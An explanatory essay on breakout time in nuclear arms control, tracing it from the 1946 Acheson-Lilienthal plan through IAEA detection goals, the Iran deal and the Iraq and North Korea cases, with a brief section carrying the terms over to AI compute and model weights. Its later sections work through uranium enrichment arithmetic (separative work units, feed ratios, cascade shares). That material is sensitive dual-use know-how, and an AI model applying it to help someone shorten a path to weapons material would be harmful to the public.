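# Breakout time in arms control: from nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence

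## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a state or organisation would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the limits on it, assuming full effort and no outside interference. The term comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it became a central measure in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Since 2025, writers on artificial intelligence have used it in proposals to limit AI development.

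Breakout time is useful because most arms-control agreements allow some of the activity that leads towards a weapon and forbid only the final steps. Members therefore need to know how quickly one of them could complete those steps. The standard example is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV protects their right to produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, which are checks on their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice.

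The trouble is that the peaceful and the military use of uranium share most of their route. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in mass. Less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot do so on its own. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, and the usual machine for the job is the centrifuge. As the IAEA's *What is Uranium?* (2023) explains, operators pump a uranium gas into fast-spinning cylinders, where the heavier isotope moves towards the wall. They collect the lighter gas from the centre and repeat the process until the concentration is high enough. Most commercial reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent. Above 20 per cent the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is above 90 per cent. (Plutonium, which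 forms in reactor fuel, is the other material for bombs.)

The physicist John Holdren writes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that about 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges can supply one large power reactor. The same machines could enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 simple bombs a year.

### Starting point, rate and end point

Breakout time depends on the violator's starting point, its rate of progress and the chosen end point. The starting point is the material, machines and know-how, declared or hidden, that the violator has when it begins. The rate is how fast it can get from there to the end point, which is the named capability at which the count stops.

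Suppose, using invented numbers, that the uranium for one bomb takes 1,000 units of enrichment work (real calculations use a standard measure called the separative work unit). A state has lawfully done 400 of those units while making reactor fuel, and its centrifuges do 50 units a month. It has 600 units left, so its breakout time is 600 / 50 = 12 months. If it doubles its centrifuges, its breakout time falls to six months. The same happens if it keeps its original centrifuges but has a hidden stock of uranium on which another 300 units of work have already been done. This calculation works only if the enrichment rate is constant, and a state that keeps adding centrifuges would finish sooner.

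A breakout time is the worst case only for the starting point that the analyst assumed, and a hidden stock could make the real time shorter. People tend to treat the figure as the worst case because the definition assumes full effort and no interference, while real programmes suffer breakdowns and sabotage. Sometimes nobody outside the programme knows the starting point well enough to give a figure at all. In May 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, Holdren judged it impossible to say how long Iran would need to obtain weapons-grade uranium, because public sources did not show how much of its earlier stock was still within reach or how many centrifuges had survived.

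The end point of breakout time is partly a choice. Analysts usually stop the count at enough material for one bomb, and they take that amount from the IAEA's "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A state with that much material still has to turn the gas into metal, shape the core and build the rest of the device. According to leaked reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), an assessment for Israel's defence minister in June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material for a weapon and about two years to build the bomb.

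Some critics think the usual end point comes too early to mean much. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that a state with material for only one bomb cannot rely on an untested warhead, but if it uses the material in a test, it reveals its aims and has nothing left to deter an attack. For the same reason, Thielmann (2014) wanted negotiators to also consider "effective breakout", the time needed to build a credible nuclear arsenal.

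*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes the production of bomb material as a bottleneck that outsiders can observe and measure comparatively well. Work on the device itself leaves fewer traces and is harder to quantify. That seems a good reason to use the early end point and stop the count at bomb material, as long as nobody reads the result as the time to a usable weapon.

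### Breakout time against detection and response

A breakout time of 12 months is neither long nor short in itself. It has to be long enough for others to notice the violation and do something about it:

breakout time > detection time + response time

Detection time runs from the start of a violation until others know of it with enough confidence to act. Response time is how long they then take to decide on action and carry it out. Suppose that in the invented case inspectors need two months to detect a violation and governments need six to respond. The total is eight months against a breakout time of 12, which leaves a margin of four. With twice as many centrifuges, the breakout time is six months and the agreement fails the test. It also fails if the state keeps its original number of centrifuges but hides the violation well enough to delay detection to seven months, because detection and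 response then take 13 months.

In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, roughly estimated how long it would take to detect a breakout by Iran. If Iran didn't try to hide it, he expected the IAEA to notice within perhaps two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two for any formal step. If Iran did try to hide it, inspectors would depend on environmental samples (swabs and dust that carry traces of nuclear material). Analyzing these takes at least two months, and a second round with Iran's explanations would take at least another month. He thought this would leave other governments only three or four months to act. These are one expert's estimates, but they show that the violator has some control over both sides of the inequality.

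There is a complication about when the clocks start. Breakout time runs from the decision, whereas detection time runs from the first forbidden act. A state that spends the first months after its decision on permitted preparations uses up part of its breakout time before there is any violation to detect. For the test, only the time from the first violation counts. (IAEA planners use "detection time" in yet another sense, for the time available to catch a step before the violator reaches the end of its route. In the inequality above it means the time that others actually take.)

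### Sneak-out, latency, leads and forecasts

Sneak-out means reaching the forbidden capability in secret, usually at undeclared sites. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, ties the usual breakout figure to an open dash using declared enrichment plants. Levite and Dalton presume that secrecy would slow the work, though they say it would be extremely difficult to estimate rigorously by how much. Secrecy also lengthens detection time, which can more than outweigh the delay.

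History suggests that states prefer to break their commitments in secret. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, counted six countries that the IAEA had found in violation: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they should have reported, and none had openly seized material under inspection. He concluded that the United States should bargain harder for transparency and concede more on the number of centrifuges. The record is strong evidence that secret sites deserve attention, but weaker evidence against limits at known sites. Acton notes that the IAEA is very good at monitoring what states declare, so states may have chosen secrecy because they saw little chance of succeeding openly. Heinonen describes how a state could combine the two routes by taking partly enriched uranium from a known plant and finishing the enrichment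 at a small hidden one. A larger declared stock would then shorten the secret route too.

Eisenstadt and Heinonen add "creep-out", in which a state builds up its permitted or half-permitted activity in small steps. In the invented example, the state moves from 400 completed units to 450 and then to 500. Its breakout time shrinks even though it has made no dash for a bomb.

A state is latent when it has the standing ability to build a weapon but has not decided to build one. Scholars define the term differently. Eisenstadt uses it for the capability whether or not intent is present, while Levite and Dalton reserve it for states that acquired the capability without any plan for a weapons option. Latency overlaps with breakout time, which can be described as a numerical measure of it. The book chapter *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* frames the question of latency as how quickly a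 government could develop a weapon if it chose to.

People easily confuse breakout time with a lead over a rival, since both are lengths of time. Breakout time is how long one party would need to reach a fixed point, such as having a weapon, and it does not depend on how close any rival is. A lead is the gap between two parties, so a state two years ahead of its rival may be ten years from a weapon or only a week away.

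Breakout time is how long an attempt would take if someone made one. A forecast of when something will happen also has to include the chance that anyone tries. Levite and Dalton write that Japan has had many of the technical capabilities for nuclear weapons since the 1970s and could probably develop them within months, but they find little public evidence of active plans to do so. As a forecast, "within months" would have been wrong for a very long time, but it may still be a sound estimate of what Japan could do.

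### The same figure with different intentions

Two states with different intentions can have the same breakout time. Suppose each has done 400 of the 1,000 units of work and owns centrifuges that do 50 units a month. The first government wants fuel for its reactors and has no interest in a bomb, while the second has decided to build one and is waiting for a crisis to distract other countries. An inspector with full access to both states' machines and stocks would calculate 12 months for each, because the starting point, rate and end point are the same.

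When the IAEA analyses the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, it deliberately does not judge whether the state intends to take one. One sound argument for this approach is that a government can change its intentions quickly and outsiders may learn of the change late or never, whereas centrifuges take time to build and inspectors can count them.

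Breakout time is misleading when people treat it as a measure of danger. The Arms Control Association gives Iran as an example. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by June 2020 its estimated breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to between three and six. Yet Iran had told the IAEA of its steps in advance, and the US State Department assessed that year that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Most states with the ability to build nuclear weapons never do so. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) assembled data on the years from 1939 to 2012 and found that nuclear latency was far more common than the spread of weapons.

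Capability can still be evidence of intent. Levite and Dalton point out that Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium had no plausible civil purpose. That evidence comes from what Iran chose to accumulate, which is not part of the breakout figure. A state might reach a breakout time of six months by adding centrifuges to supply a growing fleet of reactors, or by stockpiling material that none of its reactors need.

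### The terms for AI

A current AI model consists largely of numbers, called model weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. Computers repeatedly run the model on very large amounts of text or other data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. This takes many specialised chips. People in the field call computing capacity "compute" and count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete 10²⁴ FLOP in a little under 12 days.

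Compute is the nearest thing in AI to centrifuge capacity. Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart, because they are a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training, although running it still takes chips. Stealing the weights could therefore let a violator skip an entire training run. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, usually keep the weights of their best models private. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and cannot practically recall the copies.

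Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers train a more capable model with the same compute, or an equally capable one with less. This makes the comparison with uranium less exact. Holdren notes that the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of enriched uranium depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste, whatever technology does the separating. A better centrifuge therefore does the work faster without changing how much is needed, whereas a better training method reduces the compute still needed by everyone who learns it.

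## How much warning was thought enough, from 1946 to the Iran deal

The idea behind breakout time is almost as old as the atomic bomb. Seven months after Hiroshima, a board of consultants to the US State Department proposed a system for controlling atomic energy internationally. Its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wanted a plan with danger signals that were unmistakable and came early enough for other nations to act, alone or together.

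### The 1946 plan

The simplest plan would have been for every nation to promise not to build bombs and for inspectors to check. Barnard and colleagues thought this hopeless because inspectors would have had to judge the purpose of legal plants. They cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant against diversion would take 300 inspectors.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. Nations would keep only work that was too small in scale or too hard to convert to bomb-making. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner meant to do with the ore.

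The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would still have similar ones. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, soon known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, estimates that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Nations could run some power reactors themselves, and Barnard and colleagues expected that a state would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one such reactor into a few bombs.

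These periods were forecasts of how long the work would take, and nobody had yet set a target of one year. They also ran until a state had enough bombs to affect a war, whereas breakout time today usually ends when a state has the material for one bomb. A state that seized an enrichment plant could have reached the earlier point long before the later one.

Some of the warning time depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing bomb material with other isotopes to spoil it for weapons. The consultants hoped for much more protection than this gives, since plutonium from ordinary reactor fuel can still be made to explode. They had warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move.

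*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is vague about what other nations should do with a year of warning. Its main suggestion is that the United States could take over the plants on its own territory and prepare for atomic war. When the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, he added punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

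### Timely detection

Nations kept their own plants after all, and inspection became the main safeguard. In the early 1970s, the IAEA drew up a model agreement for members of the NPT. Its aims are timely detection of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material and deterrence through the risk of early detection. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms.

To decide what "timely" meant, the IAEA estimated conversion times, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It then set a detection goal for each type of material. The IAEA applies the goals below unless it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, in which case it can allow more time.

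| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. For this rule, the agency assumes that the state already has the workshops it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials and has built the rest of the device. The agency chose this harsh assumption deliberately, and wrote its standard inspection criteria on the premise that it could not rule out such capabilities in any state.

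Even so, the goals do not meet the requirement that breakout time exceed detection time plus response time. A state that diverted a bomb's worth of plutonium oxide the day after an inspection could finish the metal parts within three weeks, but inspectors who met their goal exactly would not notice the loss until a month had passed. For used fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest conversion time, so inspectors could promise at most to raise the alarm as the state finishes the parts.

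Measurement error is a further problem at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, the possible error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and other checks.

The goals make more sense as a means of deterrence. A government that expects inspectors to catch it within weeks may decide not to try, even if nobody could stop it in time. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence essentially impossible to quantify.

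### Timely warning in American law

American legislators wanted something stronger. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Four years later the U.S. Congress passed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which tightened the rules for countries that wanted to reprocess used American fuel, meaning to dissolve it and separate the plutonium.

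Before approving such a request for a new plant, the Secretaries of Energy and State had to judge that doing so would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They had to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion "well in advance of the time" at which the other state could make a bomb. Another part of the Act committed the United States to seeking timely detection by the IAEA, timely sharing of the information and timely use of agreed response procedures. The U.S. Congress thus asked for some time between detection and a possible bomb, but did not specify how many days.

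Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor, told colleagues that no part of the bill mattered more for preventing proliferation. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) also quotes a House report warning that "a sudden political shock" could push a state with weapons-usable material from having no weapons to having a weapons capability. This concern is very close to the modern worry about breakout.

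Separated plutonium made the test almost impossible to pass on time alone, because inspectors cannot give warning well in advance if a state needs only weeks to turn the plutonium into bomb parts. Applied strictly, the test therefore counted against letting countries without nuclear weapons hold any separated plutonium, however good the inspections were.

Japan and several European allies planned to use plutonium as fuel, and successive US administrations did not want to stop them. When these administrations applied the timely-warning test, they considered an ally's political reliability as well as the time it would need to make a bomb. GAO, Congress's auditor, found this reading legally permissible in a case about agreements with Sweden. In another opinion, GAO concluded that a proposed agreement with Japan failed the test. The agreement gave consent for as long as it was in force, including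 for plants that did not yet exist. The agreement took effect in 1988 despite GAO's conclusion. Greenberg describes 1978 to 1996 as a period in which the executive branch systematically dismantled the restrictions.

The administrations were right that risk depends on more than time, and their trust in Japan has proved justified so far. But a country's political reliability doesn't give others more time to respond if that reliability fails. Greenberg adds that nobody can sensibly judge the risk of reprocessing 30 years ahead, as officials must do when they give long-term consent.

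### Where the word came from

Specialists in missile defence and strategic arms used "breakout" in their own sense. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territories against missiles. A breakout meant preparing the parts of such a defence in advance, then deploying it faster than the other side could respond.

The large radars took years to build, longer than any other part, so the treaty restricted where they could stand. In 1983 American intelligence found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Some US officials took it as a sign that Moscow was preparing a breakout. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 but never deployed a nationwide defence. In the debates over long-range missiles, "breakout" also referred to the possibility that a country could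 quickly put stored warheads back on missiles with room for more.

Both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so each feared a sudden lead by the other rather than a first bomb. Arms control between them still used much the same method as nonproliferation, which is to limit the step that takes longest and is easiest to see.

### A year for Iran

In 2013, Iran began serious negotiations over its nuclear programme with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran could then have produced the material for one bomb in about two to three months. Almost everyone negotiating with Iran wanted that time to be longer, but they did not start with an agreed figure.

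Ploughshares Fund's *Breakout*, written during the talks, records some early positions. In November 2013 David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, wrote that a long-term deal should lengthen breakout time "preferably toward six months". Secretary of State John Kerry later told senators that "six months to 12 months" would be significantly more than Iran's breakout time then, but he would not say he would settle for it. By March 2015 President Obama was publicly describing the goal as at least a year.

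The final deal of July 2015 limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium in order to produce that result. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, breakout time would be at least 12 months for more than a decade. The same guide describes the negotiators' realistic goal as making breakout harder and less attractive, since Iran already had the technical capacity to build a bomb. A year would therefore give other governments time to detect a dash and organise a strong response, and it would make Iran expect a long period of exposure before the attempt produced anything.

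Obama described the goal as a year between seeing Iran try for a weapon and Iran being able to obtain one, which did not quite match the calculation. The 12-month estimate started when Iran began its dash, so any delay in detection shortened the warning. It also ended when Iran had enough material for a bomb, rather than when it could obtain a weapon.

Under the deal's procedures, a determined violator could use up months of a year's warning. If Iran refused to let inspectors into an undeclared site where they suspected enrichment, the IAEA and Iran had 14 days to settle the matter. A Joint Commission of the parties then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran had three days to comply. Two rounds of environmental sampling would then take at least three months, by Heinonen's estimate.

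If the parties then took the violation through the deal's dispute process, they had up to 35 days to resolve it, or longer if they agreed to extend the first stage. A party that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between Iran and the IAEA over access | 14 | 14 |
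| Decision by the Joint Commission | 7 | 21 |
| Iran complies | 3 | 24 |
| Two rounds of samples (Heinonen's estimate) | about 90 | about 114 |
| Dispute process among the parties | 35 | about 149 |
| Security Council | 30 | about 179 |

That is about six months before sanctions legally return, and they usually take much longer to hurt. The total excludes the time before inspectors become suspicious and the earlier exchange in which the IAEA asks Iran for an explanation. But governments could have run some of the steps in parallel or skipped the dispute process. The deal also did not oblige anyone to wait for sanctions before using force.

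These six months are also not directly comparable with the 12. The 12-month figure described an open dash at known plants, where inspectors would probably have noticed within a couple of weeks and would not have had to argue about access. In that case, two weeks for the IAEA's board plus 65 days for the dispute process and the Security Council comes to about three months. Disputes over access would arise mostly in a sneak-out, for which nobody could promise 12 months. The Arms Control Association notes that US intelligence agencies considered secret sites the more likely route for Iran.

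### What governments did with their warning

The case for a long breakout time depends on governments using the time. Iraq in 1990 and North Korea in 2003 are useful tests of whether they do.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Its secret enrichment programme was still far from producing enough uranium for a bomb, but it legally held highly enriched uranium in fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Soon after the invasion, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to extract the uranium from this fuel and build one bomb by April 1991.

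Other governments knew about the fuel, which Iraq had declared and IAEA inspectors checked about twice a year, but they did not know about the order. In November 1990 inspectors found the fuel in place and correctly reported no diversion, as Iraq was still preparing the equipment. Their next visit would normally have been in about May 1991, a month after the deadline for the bomb. Iraq might well have missed that very ambitious deadline, but the inspections could not be relied on to detect the diversion before Iraq had a bomb.

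In January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq to drive it out of Kuwait. Its strikes on Tuwaitha ended the crash programme before Iraq had extracted the uranium. The coalition targeted the site because of general fears about Iraq's nuclear work, not because anyone had detected a diversion. Outsiders learned of the crash programme only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the official who had run it, defected to Jordan. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, no coalition would have been in place to stop the programme.

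North Korea gave far more warning. Its original violation was secret, like the others in Acton's count, but in December 2002 it did something close to an open breakout. It announced on 12 December that it would restart its reactor at Yongbyon. Within two weeks it had removed the IAEA's seals and cameras, including those on some 8,000 used fuel rods containing enough plutonium for several bombs. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT.

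Detection time was practically zero. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February, two months after the first announcement. The Council discussed the matter in April but took no action, partly because China objected. When the board made its report, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and an attack on North Korea would have exposed Seoul to artillery fire from just across the border. Washington turned to talks, first with China and North Korea and later with South Korea, Japan and Russia as well. Meanwhile, North Korea claimed to have finished separating the plutonium by the middle of 2003. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, nearly four years after the announcement about the reactor, and the Council imposed its first broad sanctions five days later.

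The result with North Korea had been different ten years earlier. In March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the notice one day before it took effect. The United States considered military strikes while negotiating, and in October 1994 the two governments agreed to freeze the reactor and keep the fuel rods under seal. The freeze lasted eight years. North Korea took the same rods in 2002, so the agreement had stopped the work but did little to lengthen the time needed to resume it.

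The contrast between 1994 and 2003 suggests that response time depends heavily on what else governments are doing and what they fear. In 2003 even a much longer breakout time might have made no difference. It was also unclear how much was left to prevent, because American intelligence agencies believed North Korea might already have material for one or two bombs.

### Whether a year is arbitrary

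One objection to the Iranian target is that a year was simply a political choice. The Arms Control Association recalls that proposals during the talks ranged from six to 12 months, and that opponents of the finished deal complained it had achieved "only" 12. The deal's limited duration strengthens the objection. Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, when the restrictions on centrifuges had loosened. If governments need a year to respond, it is hard to see why they would need less time in 2028.

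The best reply is that any limit implies a breakout time, whether or not anyone states it. A negotiator who accepts 5,000 centrifuges and a certain stock of uranium also accepts the breakout time they allow. It seems better to compare that time with the time needed for a response than to leave it unexamined. The comparison can rule out some figures. Two to three months would have been too short even for an open dash, since the procedures alone could take about three. But the comparison cannot show that 12 months is right and ten is wrong, because no procedure determines how long governments will hesitate. Thielmann took a similar view during the talks, arguing that negotiators needed to consider how limits affect breakout time, but that this was not enough to guide a comprehensive agreement.

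Negotiators can also try to shorten the hesitation in advance, as Baruch did with his ban on vetoes. Under the Iran deal, the Security Council had to vote to keep sanctions lifted, so a veto would bring them back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later, although Iran, Russia and China disputed their legality. Iran had first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, six years before the three governments started the procedure.

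## How nuclear breakout time is calculated

The core of the calculation behind the 12-month estimate for the Iran deal can be done by hand. The analyst chooses an amount of weapons-grade uranium, calculates how much starting material and enrichment work it requires, and divides the enrichment work by the amount the available centrifuges can do in a year.

### From kilograms to days

Take 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent as the target. Enrichment splits the starting material, called the feed, into an enriched product and a depleted waste (engineers call the waste "tails"). Ideally no uranium goes missing on the way, so the amounts must balance, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235 alone:

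feed = product + waste

feed × x(feed) = product × x(product) + waste × x(waste)

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream. Together the two equations give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

feed / product = (x(product) − x(waste)) / (x(feed) − x(waste))

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. If the waste still contains 0.4 per cent, the operators need (0.9 − 0.004) / (0.00711 − 0.004) = 288 kilograms of natural uranium for one kilogram of product, or about 7,200 kilograms for the full 25 kilograms.

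The next step is to find the separative work, which depends on the amounts and concentrations of all three streams:

separative work = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets closer to being pure in either one. Enrichment turns one stream into two that are less mixed, and the separative work is the resulting increase in total value. Since V has no unit, separative work is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram is one separative work unit (SWU). *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) points out that this is a measure of effort, not of energy.

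The physicist Paul Dirac introduced the unit in an unpublished 1941 paper, according to *SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein, 2009). The formula for V follows from the practical requirement that a centrifuge's rate of separative work be the same whatever the concentration of the gas inside it, as *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008) explains. This is only possible if the second derivative of V is 1 / (x(1 − x))², and the formula above is the standard solution. A single number can therefore describe what a machine contributes at any enrichment level between natural uranium and bomb material.

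For one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium made from natural uranium, V is about 1.76 for the product, 5.47 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each value by the mass of that material and subtracting the feed term gives 1.76 + 1,571.40 − 1,402.74 = 170.42 SWU. A spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, which the Washington Institute published, gives the same result.

The last step is to divide the enrichment work required by the centrifuges' yearly capacity. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1s, its first-generation centrifuges. Kemp (2013), in *Setting a Goal for Iran Talks*, put the output of each at 0.9 SWU a year, or about 4,500 SWU in total. Producing the 25 kilograms takes 25 × 170.42 = 4,261 SWU, so the breakout time is 4,261 / 4,500 of a year, or 346 days.

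The same calculation for feed that is already enriched gives much shorter times:

| Feed | Uranium needed for 25 kg of product | SWU per kg of product | Days at 4,500 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 7,200 kg | 170.4 | 346 |
| 3.67% | 685 kg | 63.3 | 128 |
| 19.75% | 116 kg | 17.7 | 36 |
| 60% | 38 kg | 4.4 | 9 |

Iran could not have achieved the 128 days while it kept to the deal, because it would not have had 685 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium. The deal allowed it 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. About a third of the gas's weight is fluorine, so this was only 203 kilograms of uranium. (Confusing the two weights is an easy way to get a breakout estimate wrong.)

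The nine-day estimate in the bottom row is less reliable than the 346-day estimate in the top row. With so little enrichment left to do, the time depends mostly on how quickly the operators can prepare the machines, and the formula doesn't include preparation time.

Two of the inputs are also uncertain. One is the output per machine. Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute gave a range of 0.75 to 1 SWU a year for the IR-1, which would put the natural-uranium case between 307 and 410 days. An early estimate in the Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* was only about 0.5 SWU. Years of IAEA reports later narrowed the uncertainty, and the Arms Control Association cites a press report that the United States had its own cascade of IR-1s on which to test its assumptions.

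The other is the concentration of uranium-235 in the waste, which the operators choose. A state with plenty of enriched uranium can leave more uranium-235 in the waste to save time. Leaving 1.5 per cent instead of 0.4 shortens the 3.67 per cent case from 128 days to about 81, but increases the feed used from 685 kilograms to 1,020.

### Why most of the work comes early

The table shows that about 63 per cent of the work needed to produce each kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium is already done when enrichment reaches 3.67 per cent, and about 97 per cent is done when it reaches 60 per cent.

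Enriching uranium mostly means removing uranium-238, and operators remove most of it at the start. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which about seven are uranium-235, and suppose none of the seven is lost. To reach 3.5 per cent, the operators have to remove 800 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 200 atoms. Removing another 165 brings the mixture to 20 per cent. After that, they need to remove only about 23 more to reach 60 per cent and a further four to reach 90. Bernstein's *Another Dirac* (2010) compares the uranium-235 to needles that become easier to see as the feed becomes richer.

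A real plant design shows the same pattern. Glaser analysed a set of connected cascades (groups of centrifuges that pass gas to one another) that Pakistani designers apparently proposed for Libya's secret weapons programme:

| Step | Share of separative work | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 3.5% | 68% | 3,936 |
| 3.5% to 20% | 23% | 1,312 |
| 20% to 60% | 7% | 456 |
| 60% to 90% | 2% | 128 |

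A single centrifuge raises the concentration of uranium-235 only slightly, so the gas has to pass through many stages. Enriching it from 3.5 to 90 per cent takes more stages than reaching 3.5 per cent, but so little gas remains after it reaches 3.5 per cent that each later stage needs few machines.

This is why Kemp describes a stock of enriched uranium as "stored" separative work.

### How the 2015 deal changed the estimate

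The deal's main limits on enrichment correspond closely to the terms of the calculation:

| Limit | Term it acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, for 10 years | Capacity | About 4,500 SWU a year |
| 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, for 15 years | Amount of enriched feed | Enough for only 7.4 kg of weapons-grade uranium |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years | Concentration of the feed | At least 63 SWU still to do per kilogram |
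| Surplus centrifuges and their pipework in storage under IAEA monitoring | Growth of capacity during a breakout | Iran has to reinstall machines before they can help |
| Restrictions on developing advanced centrifuges, for about 10 years | Future output per machine | Delays the switch to faster models |

(The 7.4 kilograms is again calculated for waste containing 0.4 per cent uranium-235.) Other provisions blocked ways around these limits. Iran could keep 1,044 more IR-1s at Fordow, its underground plant, but could not enrich uranium there for 15 years. It had to turn its remaining uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent into reactor fuel plates, send it abroad or dilute it, and it could not build a facility to turn the plates back into gas.

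Before the deal, Iran was enriching with about 9,200 IR-1s at its main plant at Natanz and 700 at Fordow, according to *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, and it had 7.6 tons of low-enriched uranium in the form of gas. That was far more than it needed for one bomb. The ideal formula can show how much each cut contributed, if every machine again yields 0.9 SWU a year:

| | Plenty of 3.67% uranium | Only the 300 kg of gas the deal allowed |
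|---|---|---|
| 9,900 centrifuges | 65 days | 142 days |
| 5,060 centrifuges | 128 days | 281 days |

In the right-hand column, Iran makes 7.4 kilograms of the product from its permitted stock and the other 17.6 from natural uranium. That takes about 3,470 SWU, compared with 1,580 if its supply of enriched uranium is unlimited.

Cutting either the number of centrifuges or the uranium stock roughly doubles the breakout time, while cutting both raises it more than fourfold, from about two months to about nine. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) compares the inputs to sliders. Negotiators can hold the breakout time steady by moving one up and another down, for example by allowing a larger stock but fewer centrifuges.

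Reducing the stockpile can lengthen breakout time only so far, however. If Iran had also given up its last 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, the calculated time would have risen only from 281 days to 346, the figure for starting with natural uranium. Once the stockpile is gone, only limits on centrifuges can lengthen breakout time further.

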